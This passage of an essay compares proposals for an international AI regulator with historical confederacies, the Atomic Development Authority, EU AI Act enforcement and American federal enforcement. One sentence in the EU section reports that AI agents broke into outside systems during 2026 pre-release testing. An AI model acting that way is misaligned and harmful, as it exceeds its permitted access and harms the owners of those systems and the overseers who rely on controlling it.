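The order of the steps and the veto both contributed to the failure, but neither fully explains it. The Soviet Union was already working as fast as it could on a bomb. That work would have ended under an authority that owned Soviet uranium mines and whose governing board had more friends of America than of the Soviet Union. Stalin would probably have refused the consultants' version too. The plan would have worked best if nations had adopted it before any of them had the weapon, and by 1946 it was too late for that.

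### The powers an AI authority would need

The consultants looked for operations that are dangerous no matter who performs them, so that carrying one out would itself prove a breach. The closest equivalent in AI is running a very large cluster of specialised chips. If the rules allowed only an international body to own clusters above a certain size, an inspector who found one owned by anyone else could establish a breach without knowing what the owner was training.

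*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) considers a related body, a "Frontier AI Collaborative" that would develop or hold advanced AI for its members, and lists the Atomic Development Authority among the precedents. But international ownership would give much less warning in AI than in atomic energy. A government that seized a uranium plant would still have to make a bomb, while one that seized a data centre holding a finished model could use the model that day. A thief could also copy the model without seizing anything.

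Most proposals would let companies keep the clusters, under regulation. Ho and colleagues listed eight functions for international bodies, including setting standards, monitoring compliance through audits and licences, and controlling inputs such as chips. The list does not include the power to punish. A body that acted directly on firms, as Hamilton wanted the union to act on citizens, would need that power.

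The authority would have to know where the chips are. Manufacturers would report each sale, buyers would report each resale, and the authority would check the register by counting chips in data centres. Chips are easier to track than most goods because so few factories make them. One disadvantage compared with uranium is that the same chips run ordinary commercial software, so the register would cover thousands of firms that train nothing dangerous. The MIRI draft goes furthest on tracking, because it would require even small clusters to be in declared facilities.

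If each large training run needed a licence, it could not go ahead until the regulator approved it, whereas a firm that only had to notify the regulator could proceed if the regulator did nothing. A licence would protect the public from a slow or timid regulator, but it would also let one member delay a rival's company simply by raising questions. A workable rule would need a deadline and a duty to give reasons. Under the MIRI draft, American and Chinese inspectors would each have to approve a run, so either could block it by staying silent.

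To judge an application, the body would need to read training records, test the model before release and enter buildings. Trager and colleagues gave these inspections to national regulators because of the danger to trade secrets. The call that Norway and Finland launched in September 2026 does not settle who would inspect. According to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026), it asks companies to accept mandatory testing and independent audits. It also asks UN members to work towards an institution that would set standards, "facilitate verification" and bring governments together when AI systems reach certain levels of capability. Such an institution could employ inspectors or circulate other people's reports.

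An order to halt a training run is the hardest power to execute. The body could address it to the developer, the cloud company that rents out the chips, and the electricity supplier, which would make quiet disobedience harder because one of them may comply. If none does, only the host country's police can lawfully go in and switch off the machines. The MIRI draft would let its technical body order a pause but leaves execution to the host government. The Norwegian and Finnish call mentions no such order. Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* reports that Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wants every purchase of an AI system to include the buyer's right to turn it off. That would protect Barbados from a product it had bought, but not from a model that someone was training elsewhere.

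Fines are easier to enforce than halts, because a court can take money from a bank account. But they have to exceed what the firm gains by disobeying, which is difficult to ensure when firms are racing to release a product. They also have to be collectable from firms that keep their money in countries that do not recognise the body's orders.

A firm that is fined or loses its licence will want to appeal to a court. If it couldn't, the authority would decide the limits of its own powers, which is what Brutus feared federal courts would do. Appeal judges could decide those limits instead, but Brutus expected judges to enlarge the powers anyway. The members could limit this by appointing judges from different countries for single terms and letting them hear only cases about AI licences and penalties. The firm's most practical complaint would remain, because a training run delayed for a year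 while the judges deliberate may be worthless.

The authority's independence would depend on how it was funded. International organisations rely mostly on contributions from governments, which are in effect requisitions, and a UN member can lose its vote in the General Assembly if it falls two years behind. A body that regulated American companies and depended on American contributions would have to be careful not to antagonise the United States. It could instead charge a fee on each registered chip. If the world bought 400 billion dollars' worth of AI chips in a year, a fee of 0.1 per cent would raise 400 million dollars, roughly the regular budget of the IAEA. Chip manufacturers could collect the fee as part of the price, which would be as simple as collecting the import duties with which Brutus wanted to fund the union.

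No government has proposed a body with all these powers. Ho and colleagues doubted that adequate monitoring was possible across major geopolitical divides, and thought agreement might come first on risks from smaller rivalries.

### The European Commission and the model developers

One international body already has several of these powers over AI developers. The European Union's AI Act puts duties directly on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, the versatile systems behind chatbots and agents. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these duties through its AI Office. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), national authorities supervise most other AI systems, while the AI Office deals with the model providers itself. Providers of the most advanced models must deal with risks of large-scale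 harm, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control.

The duties took effect in August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them began on 2 August 2026. Under *Article 91* in the European Commission's text of the Act, it can demand documents and information from a provider. *Article 92* lets it test a model, appoint independent experts to help, and ask for access to the source code. Under *Article 93*, it can ask a provider to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's sale or withdraw it from the European market. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169*, which reproduces part of the Act's preamble, makes clear that the Commission can fine a provider for ignoring these requests.

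A fine can reach 15 million euros or three per cent of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with sales of 40 billion euros, the limit is 1.2 billion, or about eleven days of sales. Some companies might pay that to release a model months before a competitor. Withdrawal from a market of some 450 million people is the stronger threat. The Commission must give a provider a hearing before fining it, and under *Article 101* the EU's Court of Justice can review the amount without limit and can also raise it.

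So far the Commission has mostly asked companies for information. It sent the first formal requests on 24 August 2026 according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Mondaq reports that one set asked developers of some of the most advanced models about safety, security and outside testing, and the other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. In November, Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents, including how many there had been and where the EU was affected. Campaigners were urging it to move on to evaluations, fines and withdrawals.

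The Commission has no bailiffs to collect its fines. Article 299 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (2020) leaves that work to national authorities, an arrangement the EU inherited from the Coal and Steel Community of the 1950s. If the Commission fines a company that has an account in Ireland, an Irish authority checks only that the decision is genuine and then attaches an order for enforcement. The Commission can then have the money collected under Irish procedure, as any creditor could. Irish courts can hear complaints about how the collectors behave, but only the Court of Justice can suspend the collection.

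This rule would have helped the owners of the *Lusanna*, because it leaves enforcement to Irish officials but requires them to carry out even decisions they dislike. Hamilton hoped an oath would bind state officers in the same way. The rule works because Irish judges regard EU law as part of their own law, a condition Niebuhr would have thought necessary.

The arrangement stops at the EU's borders. If the company kept all its assets in California, no treaty would oblige an American court to collect the fine, and the Commission would have to rely on the company's wish to keep selling in Europe. Its power is therefore partly a power to exclude, applied to a firm instead of a state. Exclusion also comes too late to prevent some harms. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* points out that the 2026 incidents in which AI agents broke into outside systems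 happened during testing, before the companies had released the models, so keeping the models off the European market would not have prevented them.

Governments also sometimes object when a foreign regulator fines their companies. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that when the European Commission announced a fine of 890 million euros on Google under a law other than the AI Act, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would face serious consequences.

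### Where the talks stand in late 2026

Governments are discussing a global institution for AI more seriously than they were two years ago, when the UN's advisory body declined to recommend one. Diario de Pernambuco's *Grupo de países quer criar um órgão de supervisão global da IA* (2026) reported that the Norwegian and Finnish call for one had 22 signatories in September, including Germany, Spain and the European Commission. The United States, China, Britain, France and Italy had not signed, and the signatories did not ask for slower development. HeadTopics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados* reported that 32 states and the Commission had signed by November.

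Other governments have their own plans. President Macron of France launched a separate Paris Call for AI Security, which 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders have signed. dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* quotes him as arguing that companies should have to accept the Call's principles to get access to markets, which is close to what the EU already does. Canada has proposed a Technology Stability Board for AI, a name that recalls the Financial Stability Board, where national financial regulators coordinate without giving orders to banks. China wants a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), written largely by researchers in Beijing, favours a system centred on the UN.

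On 23 November the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, closed a summit in Barbados by asking governments to agree within a year on a common framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. His technology envoy had said beforehand that the framework would help countries build their own safety systems and would not be a treaty or a regulation. Berliner Zeitung found no sign that the United States or China had committed to the idea, though the two have set up a hotline about AI. In September, according to The Brussels Times, Trump had gathered American technology executives to sign an agreement that relies mainly on self-regulation.

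None of these initiatives would let an international body license, halt or fine a developer. Gabriel Accascina, in *UN Approaching AI From Wrong Side* (2026), complained in July that no multilateral body even had technical staff who could examine a laboratory's work. He suggested starting with such a staff, on the model of the IAEA, so that the 191 countries without a British or American testing institute could get the same assurance about new models. Companies that already submit models voluntarily to those two institutes might agree to this modest request, but the UN would still have no power to act on what its inspectors found.

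Political changes could affect the prospects for a global AI regulator. Democrats won both houses of the US Congress in November, partly because voters worried about AI and data centres. Uuk, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that the EU hopes this will make a global agreement easier and is pursuing one through the G7, the G20 and the UN. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, and in September Digital Journal's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026) reported that a candidate to succeed him wanted AI regulated like nuclear arms. The General Assembly is due to hold an informal meeting on AI on 15 December to build support for the next round of UN talks in May 2027.

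## Did confederations fail because they legislated for states?

Hamilton blamed the Confederation's failure on its making laws for states rather than individuals. People who argue that an AI regulator must act directly on firms because leagues of states always fail rely on his diagnosis. If the Confederation's requisitions failed for another reason, such as a shortage of coin, the 1780s are much weaker evidence about how to design an AI regulator.

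### Four explanations

Hamilton thought a legislature asked to carry out another body's order would judge the order for itself and often do nothing. Economists who study shared goods offer a second explanation, free riding. Each state got its share of defence and national credit whether or not it paid, so each had a reason to let the others pay. A third explanation is that the states could not pay, because the country was in a postwar depression and had little gold or silver.

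The fourth explanation is that Congress had too few powers. *Impost Begat Convention*, an article in the *Albany Law Review*, argues that the league would have survived with minor changes if Congress had possessed an adequate tax of its own. This is closer to Hamilton's view than it looks, because the missing power was a power over individuals. Merchants would have paid the import duty that Congress wanted, and although the plan of 1783 let the states appoint the collectors, Congress could have dismissed them. Hamilton thought the union needed more of this power and wanted to replace the league, while the article implies that one direct tax would have been enough.

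### What the states paid

In October 1781 Congress asked the states for 8,000,000 dollars for the following year. An early Treasury account in the collection Documenting the American South, which almost certainly covers this call, credits them with 422,161 dollars, about five per cent.

| State | Quota (dollars) | Paid (dollars) | Share paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rhode Island | 216,684 | 37,785 | 17.4% |
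| Pennsylvania | 1,120,794 | 107,925 | 9.6% |
| New Jersey | 485,679 | 39,537 | 8.1% |
| Connecticut | 747,196 | 54,255 | 7.3% |
| Massachusetts | 1,307,596 | 92,846 | 7.1% |
| Maryland | 933,996 | 42,119 | 4.5% |
| Virginia | 1,307,594 | 35,710 | 2.7% |
| New York | 373,598 | 8,984 | 2.4% |
| New Hampshire | 373,598 | 3,000 | 0.8% |
| North Carolina | 622,677 | 0 | 0 |
| South Carolina | 373,598 | 0 | 0 |
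| Delaware | 112,085 | 0 | 0 |
| Georgia | 24,905 | 0 | 0 |

Rhode Island blocked the import duty of 1781, but it had paid a larger share of its quota than any other state. It was evidently willing to contribute, even though it refused to let Congress tax merchants. The zeros for South Carolina and Georgia are misleading because both states had fed the southern army and the Treasury had not yet received their accounts.

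More money came in later. A 1786 Board of Treasury circular, also in Documenting the American South, lists payments of 1,329,009 dollars up to the end of 1783 and another 2,124,800 from then until June 1786. About a third of the second sum came in "indents", certificates for interest on the public debt, which the states could collect as taxes and hand in. The states had paid 42 per cent of what the Board counted as owing, excluding the call of August 1786, which was not yet due.

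That percentage is too high. The Board's total of 11,977,062 dollars equals half the 8,000,000 call plus 1,200,000 from September 1782, 3,000,000 from 1785 and 3,777,062 from 1786. So the Board seems to have left out the other half of the first call and the 2,000,000 that Congress requested for 1783. With both included, the states had paid about 24 per cent.

Historians' figures for single years conflict. Financial History puts compliance at roughly half in 1781 and 1782, which is hard to reconcile with the Treasury's account unless that estimate includes supplies. For the requisition of August 1786, Johnson (2005), in *The Rise of the Righteous Anger*, reports that Congress collected $663, while Financial History (2015) gives two per cent, or about $75,000. The two counts may end at different dates. By either figure, this last requisition before the Constitution raised almost nothing.

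Ferguson (1961), in *The Power of the Purse*, a history of the period's public finance, judged that the postwar requisitions worked up to a point, because they nearly covered the ordinary cost of the federal government. The Board's figures are consistent with this. In the two and a half years to June 1786, its receipts in coin, apart from a special credit to South Carolina, exceeded that cost by only 39,032 dollars, which left almost nothing for the debt. Foreign loans had covered the shortfall until 1785, when the Board told the states that it had spent them all. Congress then stopped paying interest to France.

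### Why did any state pay?

Suppose that each dollar Congress receives buys three dollars' worth of defence and credit for the union, and that a state with a tenth of the union gets a tenth of the benefit. Congress asks that state for 100,000 dollars, its share of a total of 1,000,000. If it pays, its citizens gain 30,000 dollars' worth of benefit, so it ends up 70,000 dollars worse off than if it had not paid, whether or not the other twelve states pay. Yet if all thirteen pay their shares, the state gets 300,000 dollars' worth of benefit for its 100,000.

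With these numbers, only a state that received more than a third of the benefits would gain by paying alone. Virginia, the largest state, had about 17 per cent of the 1786 quota. A farmer deciding whether to pay his state tax faces the same calculation on a smaller scale, so individuals have the same incentive to free ride as governments. He pays because the collector can seize his property. On this view, the form of the law matters only because it is easier to penalise a farmer than a legislature.

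In *Collective Action and the Provision of Public Goods* (2000), the political scientist Keith Dougherty applied this reasoning to the Confederation and concluded that normally one state, or none, would be expected to contribute. But nine of the thirteen states had already paid something toward the $8,000,000 call by the early accounting, so the simple model fails.

*State Contributions and Private Interests*, another chapter of the same book, suggests that states paid when they got something in return that others did not. Suppose Congress spends most of the 100,000 dollars inside the state that paid it, on beef for an army camped there or on interest to creditors who live there, and this spending is worth 80,000 dollars to residents. The state's total benefit is then 110,000 dollars, so it has a reason to pay. Dougherty found that states were more likely to fill their quotas when the Continental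 army was nearer or when their citizens held more of the public debt.

His *An Empirical Test of Federalist and Anti-Federalist Theories of State Contributions, 1775-1783* (2009) uses requisitions for troops to compare two explanations of why state politicians sent soldiers. Federalists claimed that politicians sent soldiers when the army was protecting their own state, while Anti-Federalists claimed that politicians acted out of duty to the union. The results mostly favoured the Federalists.

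These findings rest on only thirteen states, and the location of armies was not random. A state with an army nearby also had an enemy nearby, and its farmers could sell food for cash. The debt measure has a similar problem. According to Ferguson, creditors lived mainly in New England and the middle states, and Pennsylvanians alone held more than a third of one large class of federal certificates. Pennsylvania also had Philadelphia, a busy port where coin entered the country. A state with many creditors may have paid more because it had more coin.

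Private benefits could also turn a state away from Congress. When Congress stopped paying interest on these certificates in 1782, Pennsylvania decided to pay its own citizens. It gave them its own interest certificates and levied a tax of 225,000 pounds, half of which taxpayers could pay in those certificates. Other states did much the same. Ferguson adds that a willing state could not be sure that money it sent to Congress would come back as interest to its own creditors, because other states were bound to fall short. Madison described this distrust in 1787.

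*The Articles of Confederation Shows the Need for Direct Taxation?*, a dissenting paper from the Mercatus Center, argues that the difficulty of raising money was a benefit of the system. If the states refused to pay for things that were not worth the money, their refusal was a sensible check on Congress. This argument is harder to make about the French loans, which had paid for a war that all thirteen states had wanted to win.

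### Coin and willingness

The states taxed heavily in the 1780s but collected mostly paper. By Ferguson's figures, Virginia took in 4,660,000 dollars in the first years after the war, only 1,290,000 of it in coin. Much of the money went to the states' own war debts. The Mises Institute's *Conceived in Liberty*, a history hostile to central government, cites an estimate that interest took between 50 and 90 per cent of state spending. In New Hampshire, according to Macmillan's *The Requisition of 1785 and Shays’s Rebellion, 1786–1787*, town meetings voted not to pay the 1785 requisition because they could not afford it, and in 1786 two hundred armed men surrounded the state capitol.

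The best evidence for a shortage of coin comes from a demand that the states met. Congress had asked them to collect its old paper money, the Continental dollar, through taxes and send it in to be destroyed. *State Redemption of the Continental Dollar, 1779-1790* (2012) tracks these shipments and finds that from 1781 to 1789 the states as a whole stayed well ahead of schedule, though some did much better than others. This was an order to governments and carried no penalty, but most of them obeyed it, at a time when they had plenty of the paper and little gold.

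This success is also consistent with Hamilton's argument. Congress set the schedule in 1779, years in advance, so it resembled the precise treaties for which he made an exception. The case is evidence only against the cruder claim that states never obey a common body without compulsion.

Inability to pay does not explain why the states fell short on their requisitions after the war. Dougherty (2000), in *The History of State Compliance*, found that the states were then more able to raise money and less willing to send it. Cain and Dougherty (1999), in *Suppressing Shays' Rebellion*, similarly found that the states had enough resources to fund a national army when indebted Massachusetts farmers rebelled in 1786 and 1787. New Jersey refused the 1785 requisition on the ground that its people already paid duties to New York and Pennsylvania on goods imported through those states, and it did not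 claim to be too poor to pay.

In its 1786 circular, the Board of Treasury blamed the way the states wrote their tax laws. The states mixed federal taxes with their own and relied on direct taxes, whose yield depended on how hard the collectors worked. These were failures of execution, and a state could make them even when its legislature sincerely voted to comply. They support Hamilton's view that an order is weak if thirteen legislatures have to turn it into law, whether or not he was right about the legislators' motives.

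The explanations are more compatible than their supporters suggest. The shortage of coin probably kept payments low everywhere, while private benefits explain some of the differences between states and the decline after the army went home. Hamilton's explanation is most useful for the years after 1785, when Congress saw the states defaulting and could do nothing about it. But the league's form did not determine how much the states paid, since payments varied greatly while the form stayed the same.

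### The cases Publius used

In 1786 Madison read the history of earlier leagues, partly in books that Thomas Jefferson sent him from France. His *Notes on Ancient and Modern Confederacies* cover six of them and list the defects of most. By April 1787 he had concluded that default was "radically and permanently inherent" in such systems. He drew on the notes at the Convention and in *Federalist 18*, *19* and *20*. The historical record supports him on default much better than it supports the further claim that default destroys the union.

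Madison probably gave too much weight to one Greek case, the Amphictyonic League. *Partly National, Partly Federal* (Journal of the American Revolution, 2021) quotes his summary of its oath, in which members swore to defend one another, punish anyone who robbed the temple at Delphi, and never divert a member's rivers. Edward Freeman argued in his *History of Federal Government* (1863) that the league was a religious body that looked after a shrine, and most historians now agree. Its failure to govern Greece is therefore poor evidence about confederations.

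The other five were political unions, and two later ones belong beside them.

| Union | Years | How it raised money | Force against members | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Achaean League | 280–146 BC | Contributions from cities | Yes, including Messene in 182 BC | Rome conquered it |
| Lycian League | 167 BC–AD 43 | Contributions in proportion to votes | Little recorded | Rome annexed it |
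| Holy Roman Empire | 962–1806 | Quotas from territories | Often, mostly against weak ones | It dissolved under pressure from Napoleon |
| Old Swiss Confederacy | 1291–1798 | No common treasury | Several civil wars | France invaded |
| Dutch Republic | 1579–1795 | Provincial quotas and customs duties | Yes | France invaded and Dutch rebels took over |
| Swiss Confederation of 1815 | 1815–1848 | Quotas from cantons | War of 1847 | The cantons adopted a new constitution |
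| German Confederation | 1815–1866 | Quotas from states | Several times, and finally against Prussia | Prussia left and won the war |

The first five confederations lasted between 134 and 844 years, compared with eight for the Articles of Confederation, and each ended under pressure from a much larger power. The same powers also destroyed kingdoms and centralised republics. A stronger union might have held out longer, but these endings do not show that the confederations failed because they governed through their members.

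CSAC's *Federalist 18* (2024) repeats the Greek historian Polybius's claim that the Achaean cities had the same laws, weights and money. Polybius, the son of an Achaean politician, exaggerated: the cities kept local laws, and many struck their own coins. He also recorded that around 219 BC three western cities, which the league had failed to protect, stopped paying their contributions and hired their own soldiers. In 183 BC Messene left the league, and the league forced it back the next year. The league lasted another 36 years after that war, although Hamilton expected such wars to end a union.

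Hamilton thought the Achaean and Lycian leagues had done best because they depended least on giving orders to their members. His evidence for the Lycians was weak. In *Federalist 9* he repeated Montesquieu's claim that the league's council appointed the cities' own judges and magistrates. The ancient source, the geographer Strabo, wrote that the cities supplied judges and magistrates in proportion to their votes, and historians usually take him to mean the league's officials.

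### The Empire and the Dutch

The Holy Roman Empire, a union of hundreds of German and neighbouring territories under an elected emperor, had more success making demands on governments than taxing individuals, because it had no officers of its own. In 1495 its assembly voted the Common Penny, a tax on every adult, but the Empire relied on parish priests and local rulers to collect it, and little money arrived. In 1521 the Empire instead gave each territory a quota of soldiers or their cost, about 4,000 cavalry and 20,000 infantry in all. The quotas lasted for centuries, and late in the sixteenth century, when Ottoman armies threatened Austria, the territories paid most of what the assembly requested.

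*Federalist 19* describes how the Duke of Bavaria occupied the small city of Donauwörth in 1607 to carry out an imperial judgment, then kept the city. The story is broadly accurate, and later cases also fit Madison's warning that coercion would work only against small states. Neighbouring princes acting for the Empire entered Mecklenburg in 1719 and eventually removed its duke, but the army the Empire sent against Prussia in 1757 lost badly at Rossbach. Peter Wilson argues in *The Holy Roman Empire* (2016) that the Empire worked mainly by consensus and that historians were wrong to treat it as a failed national state. Small territories gained a good deal from courts that could restrain their neighbours.

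In *Federalist 20*, Madison and Hamilton quoted a writer who thought the Dutch inland provinces could not pay "an equal quota". The provinces had agreed on very unequal quotas, under which Holland paid about 58 per cent. The free-rider calculation predicts this for a union with one dominant member, since Holland gained enough from defence to pay much of the cost itself. Marjolein 't Hart, in *The Making of a Bourgeois State* (1993), credits much of the republic's financial strength to local control of taxes and loans. The Dutch fought Spain and then France while borrowing at lower interest rates than most monarchies paid. But some provinces were often behind with their payments, and the union had no uniform taxes until 1806, after the republic had fallen.

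It is also true that the Dutch sometimes collected quotas by force. In 1600 the States General, the union's assembly, built a fortress to control the city of Groningen, which had refused to pay. *Federalist 20* suggests that force was possible because Holland could coerce the other provinces, but in 1650 the army moved against Holland itself. The province wanted to pay for fewer soldiers after the peace with Spain, so William II, who commanded the army, jailed six of its leaders and sent troops against Amsterdam, its largest city, which then made concessions. The republic lasted until 1795.

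Publius explained such long lives by arguing that outside danger held weak unions together. Madison and Hamilton wrote that the neighbouring powers forced the Dutch to unite "to a certain degree". This is plausible, but if every failure is due to the form of the union and every survival to its enemies, no case can count against Hamilton. The claim can only be tested through a prediction, such as that members pay more when danger is near. The Empire's experience with the Ottomans and the fall in American payments after 1783 both fit this prediction.

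### War inside the Swiss and German leagues

*Federalist 19* said that the Swiss had no common treasury, troops or courts, which was roughly right. Their cantons fought one another several times, mostly over religion, but stayed together. In 1815, after Napoleon's fall, they signed a treaty that gave each canton a quota of men and money. In 1845, after Protestant and liberal volunteers attacked Lucerne for inviting Jesuits to teach, seven Catholic cantons formed a separate alliance, the Sonderbund. In 1847 a majority in the Diet, the cantons' common assembly, declared the alliance illegal and ordered it to dissolve. When the alliance refused, the Diet sent about 100,000 men against it and won in under four weeks, with roughly a hundred dead.

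In 1847 the Swiss Diet ordered the Sonderbund, a league of seven Catholic cantons, to dissolve. It enforced the order by war, as Hamilton had said a union must when it gives orders to member governments. Contrary to his prediction, the war strengthened the union. Austria and France sympathised with the Sonderbund but were too slow to rescue it. The constitution of 1848 created an elected chamber, gave the federal government control of customs duties and the post, and let federal law apply directly to citizens. The cantons kept direct taxes, schools and police, and their officers carried out most federal laws. Because the quarrel was about religion and the balance of power, the war does little to explain why members of a confederation fail to pay their contributions.

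The German Confederation, also founded in 1815, had a formal procedure for using troops against a disobedient member. It worked against small states, but Prussia and Austria were too strong for it. In June 1866, during a dispute over the duchy of Holstein, Austria asked the other members to mobilise against Prussia, and they agreed by nine votes to six. Prussia declared the Confederation dissolved and beat Austria and its allies within weeks. The Swiss and German cases support the narrower claim in *Federalist 20* that a union cannot use force against a member strong enough to resist.

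Another German league, the Zollverein, also worked through its members but did much better. Prussia led this customs union from 1834. The members' own officers collected a common tariff at the border, and the governments divided the money by population. Changes needed every member's agreement. By most accounts the members went on collecting and sharing the duties in 1866 while some of their armies were fighting each other. Each government received money it would lose by leaving, which is the kind of private benefit that Dougherty found had motivated the American payments. The Zollverein is also a strong case for exclusion as a sanction.

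### Evidence that would separate the explanations

For the 1780s, a researcher could compare each state's yearly payments with the coin it took in at its ports, the federal debt its citizens held, its distance from the army, and the other states' payments the year before. If coin mattered most, the main problem was poverty. A strong effect of the other states' payments would suggest distrust, and strong effects of debt and distance from the army would suggest free riding. Thirteen states over a few years may be too little data to separate these explanations, since the states with ports also tended to be the ones with creditors.

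Even good results would not test Hamilton's explanation, because every requisition had the same form. A direct test needs a union that changed whom its rules bind and kept everything else the same. The Empire used the same weak machinery to collect its tax on persons and its quotas, but it also changed what it asked for. The Swiss changed their powers, their institutions and the form of their laws at once. The European Union comes closer to a fair test because it issues two kinds of law that national officials enforce. Directives tell governments to pass laws, while regulations bind people and companies as soon as they take effect. A study could pair directives and regulations on similar subjects and compare how many firms comply with each in the same country. If firms comply equally well with both in countries that pass directives into national law on time, Hamilton's point would apply mainly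 to the step where a legislature can fail to act.

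## Does authority over firms and persons remove the need to coerce states?

Hamilton expected that a union that governed individuals would have little need to fight its member states. Four conflicts in the United States between 1791 and 1865 tested this. The federal government could enforce its laws without a war when the state concerned helped or resisted alone, but not when many states resisted together.

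### Four conflicts over federal law

In 1791 Congress taxed distilled spirits, the sort of internal tax that Brutus had feared. Farmers beyond the Appalachians resented it because they turned much of their grain into whiskey, which was cheaper to carry over the mountains. In July 1794 a federal marshal near Pittsburgh served court papers on distillers who had ignored the tax, and several hundred armed men burned down the regional inspector's house. After a Supreme Court justice certified, as the militia law required, that the resistance was too strong for the courts and marshals, President Washington called up nearly 13,000 militiamen from Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Maryland and Virginia. The rebels scattered before the army reached them. Juries convicted two men of treason, and Washington pardoned both.

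George Mason had asked the Convention whether the militia of one state would march into another to collect taxes, and in 1794 it did. But the soldiers were not fighting Pennsylvania, whose governor had first wanted to leave the matter to the state's own courts and then supplied troops. This was much as Hamilton had promised, but the tax still failed. If enough people ignore a direct law, they can defeat it without any help from a legislature. According to *Commandeering and Constitutional Change* (Campbell 2013), the excise went uncollected in many parts of the country, and Congress repealed it in 1802. In Kentucky the government could hardly find a lawyer willing to prosecute distillers.

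In 1832 the opponent was a state government. A South Carolina convention declared the federal tariffs void in the state and forbade anyone to collect them there after 1 February 1833. It required state officials and jurors to swear to uphold this decision, and barred appeals to the US Supreme Court. This was the open defiance that Hamilton had expected to be rare. But many people in the state objected, and no other state joined South Carolina.

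Congress responded with the Force Bill, which President Jackson signed on 2 March 1833. It let him move customs houses into forts or onto ships, demand the duties in cash and use the army and navy if necessary. A collector on a ship in Charleston harbour could hold a cargo until the importer paid, and South Carolina would have had to attack a federal vessel to stop him. On the same day Jackson signed a law that cut the tariff in steps until 1842. South Carolina then withdrew its ban on collecting the tariff and, to save face, declared the Force Bill void.

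So the union avoided a battle but gave up part of the tax. Because the threat and the concession came at the same time, nobody can say which persuaded South Carolina. Congress made a similar concession in the 1780s when it gave land to Connecticut.

The fugitive slave laws reversed the usual sides, with northern states resisting a federal law that southern states wanted. The act of 1793 relied partly on state magistrates to return people who had escaped from slavery. In *Prigg v. Pennsylvania* (1842) Justice Joseph Story wrote that the states could not be compelled to enforce the Constitution's fugitive slave clause. Massachusetts, Pennsylvania and other states then forbade their officers to help and closed their jails to slave catchers. In 1850 Congress gave these cases to federal commissioners, who earned ten dollars for each person they sent into slavery and five for each person they released.

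The federal government could enforce the Fugitive Slave Act when it was willing to pay for it, but it could not do so often. In 1854 troops guarded Anthony Burns through the streets of Boston to a ship that took him back to Virginia, at an estimated cost of $40,000 or more. The census counted about 1,000 escapes in 1850 and 800 in 1860, yet federal officers returned only a few hundred people in the whole decade. Northerners were morally right to obstruct the law, but the same methods would also obstruct a good one.

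Wisconsin went further. In 1854 Sherman Booth, a newspaper editor, helped a crowd free a man named Joshua Glover from a Milwaukee jail. Federal officers arrested Booth, but the state's supreme court released him and held the act of 1850 unconstitutional. The US Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision in 1859. The Wisconsin court refused to file the order, but federal marshals arrested Booth again and held him in the Milwaukee custom house, a federal building. The union overcame a state court's open defiance by arresting one man, as Hamilton had claimed direct law would allow. It could do so because it had its own marshals and a place to hold him.

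The federal judge, prosecutor and marshal in South Carolina resigned after Lincoln won the election of November 1860. President Buchanan told Congress in December that he could no longer carry out court orders in the state, and that Congress had no power to make war on a state. Hamilton had wanted the union to employ local men because people would trust them, but in 1860 these men were loyal to South Carolina.

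Eleven states eventually left the union. When Lincoln called out 75,000 militiamen in April 1861, he described the enemy as "combinations too powerful to be suppressed" by the courts, language from the militia law that Washington had also used. Legally, the union was still enforcing its statutes against individuals, but in practice it fought the seceding states' governments for four years, and at least 620,000 soldiers died.

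Hamilton had exempted such conflicts from his argument as outside "any ordinary rules of calculation". That is fair, but it means his argument covers ordinary disobedience and leaves out the worst wars. A looser league might have let the southern states leave peacefully, but slavery would then probably have lasted longer there, so a union should not be judged only by the number of wars it avoids.

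### Borrowing the states' officers

Burns and Booth show how much depends on who enforces the law. A common body can hire its own officers or order its members' officers to do the work. American lawyers call the second method commandeering, and the US Supreme Court now forbids Congress to use it on the states.

In *New York v. United States* (1992) the Court struck down the part of a radioactive waste law that required each state to regulate the waste by federal standards or take ownership of it. *Printz v. United States* (1997) concerned a law that required local police chiefs and sheriffs to check the backgrounds of handgun buyers. The Court held that Congress could not give orders to state executive officers either.

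In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), New Jersey wanted to legalise sports betting, but a federal law forbade states to authorise it. The Court saw no real difference between ordering a state to pass a law and forbidding it to repeal one. Congress could still ban sports betting directly. The Court also said that a federal law can override state law only if it regulates private persons. Hamilton's advice to address individuals has thus become a constitutional requirement.

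The main modern argument for the rule is accountability. If a sheriff enforces a federal programme, voters may blame him for a policy that Congress chose, and Congress can take credit for the programme without paying for it.

Yet *Printz* also rejected Hamilton's plan, in *Federalist 27*, to use state officers as auxiliaries, treating it as the extreme view of a man who wanted federal power. Campbell argues that the plan, written in 1787, was instead a concession to people who feared a large federal staff. In the early 1780s, Hamilton and Robert Morris, who managed Congress's finances, had insisted that collectors of the proposed import duty should answer only to Congress. Their opponents remembered British customs officers and wanted state officers to collect it.

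The Anti-Federalists kept this view in the first Congress. Elbridge Gerry, who had refused to sign the Constitution, said that "nothing could be plainer" than the union's right to call on state officers. Josiah Parker of Virginia imagined federal revenue men "prying into every man's house and affairs". The Anti-Federalists even opposed federal pay for state officers who did the work, because they thought it would change the officers' loyalties.

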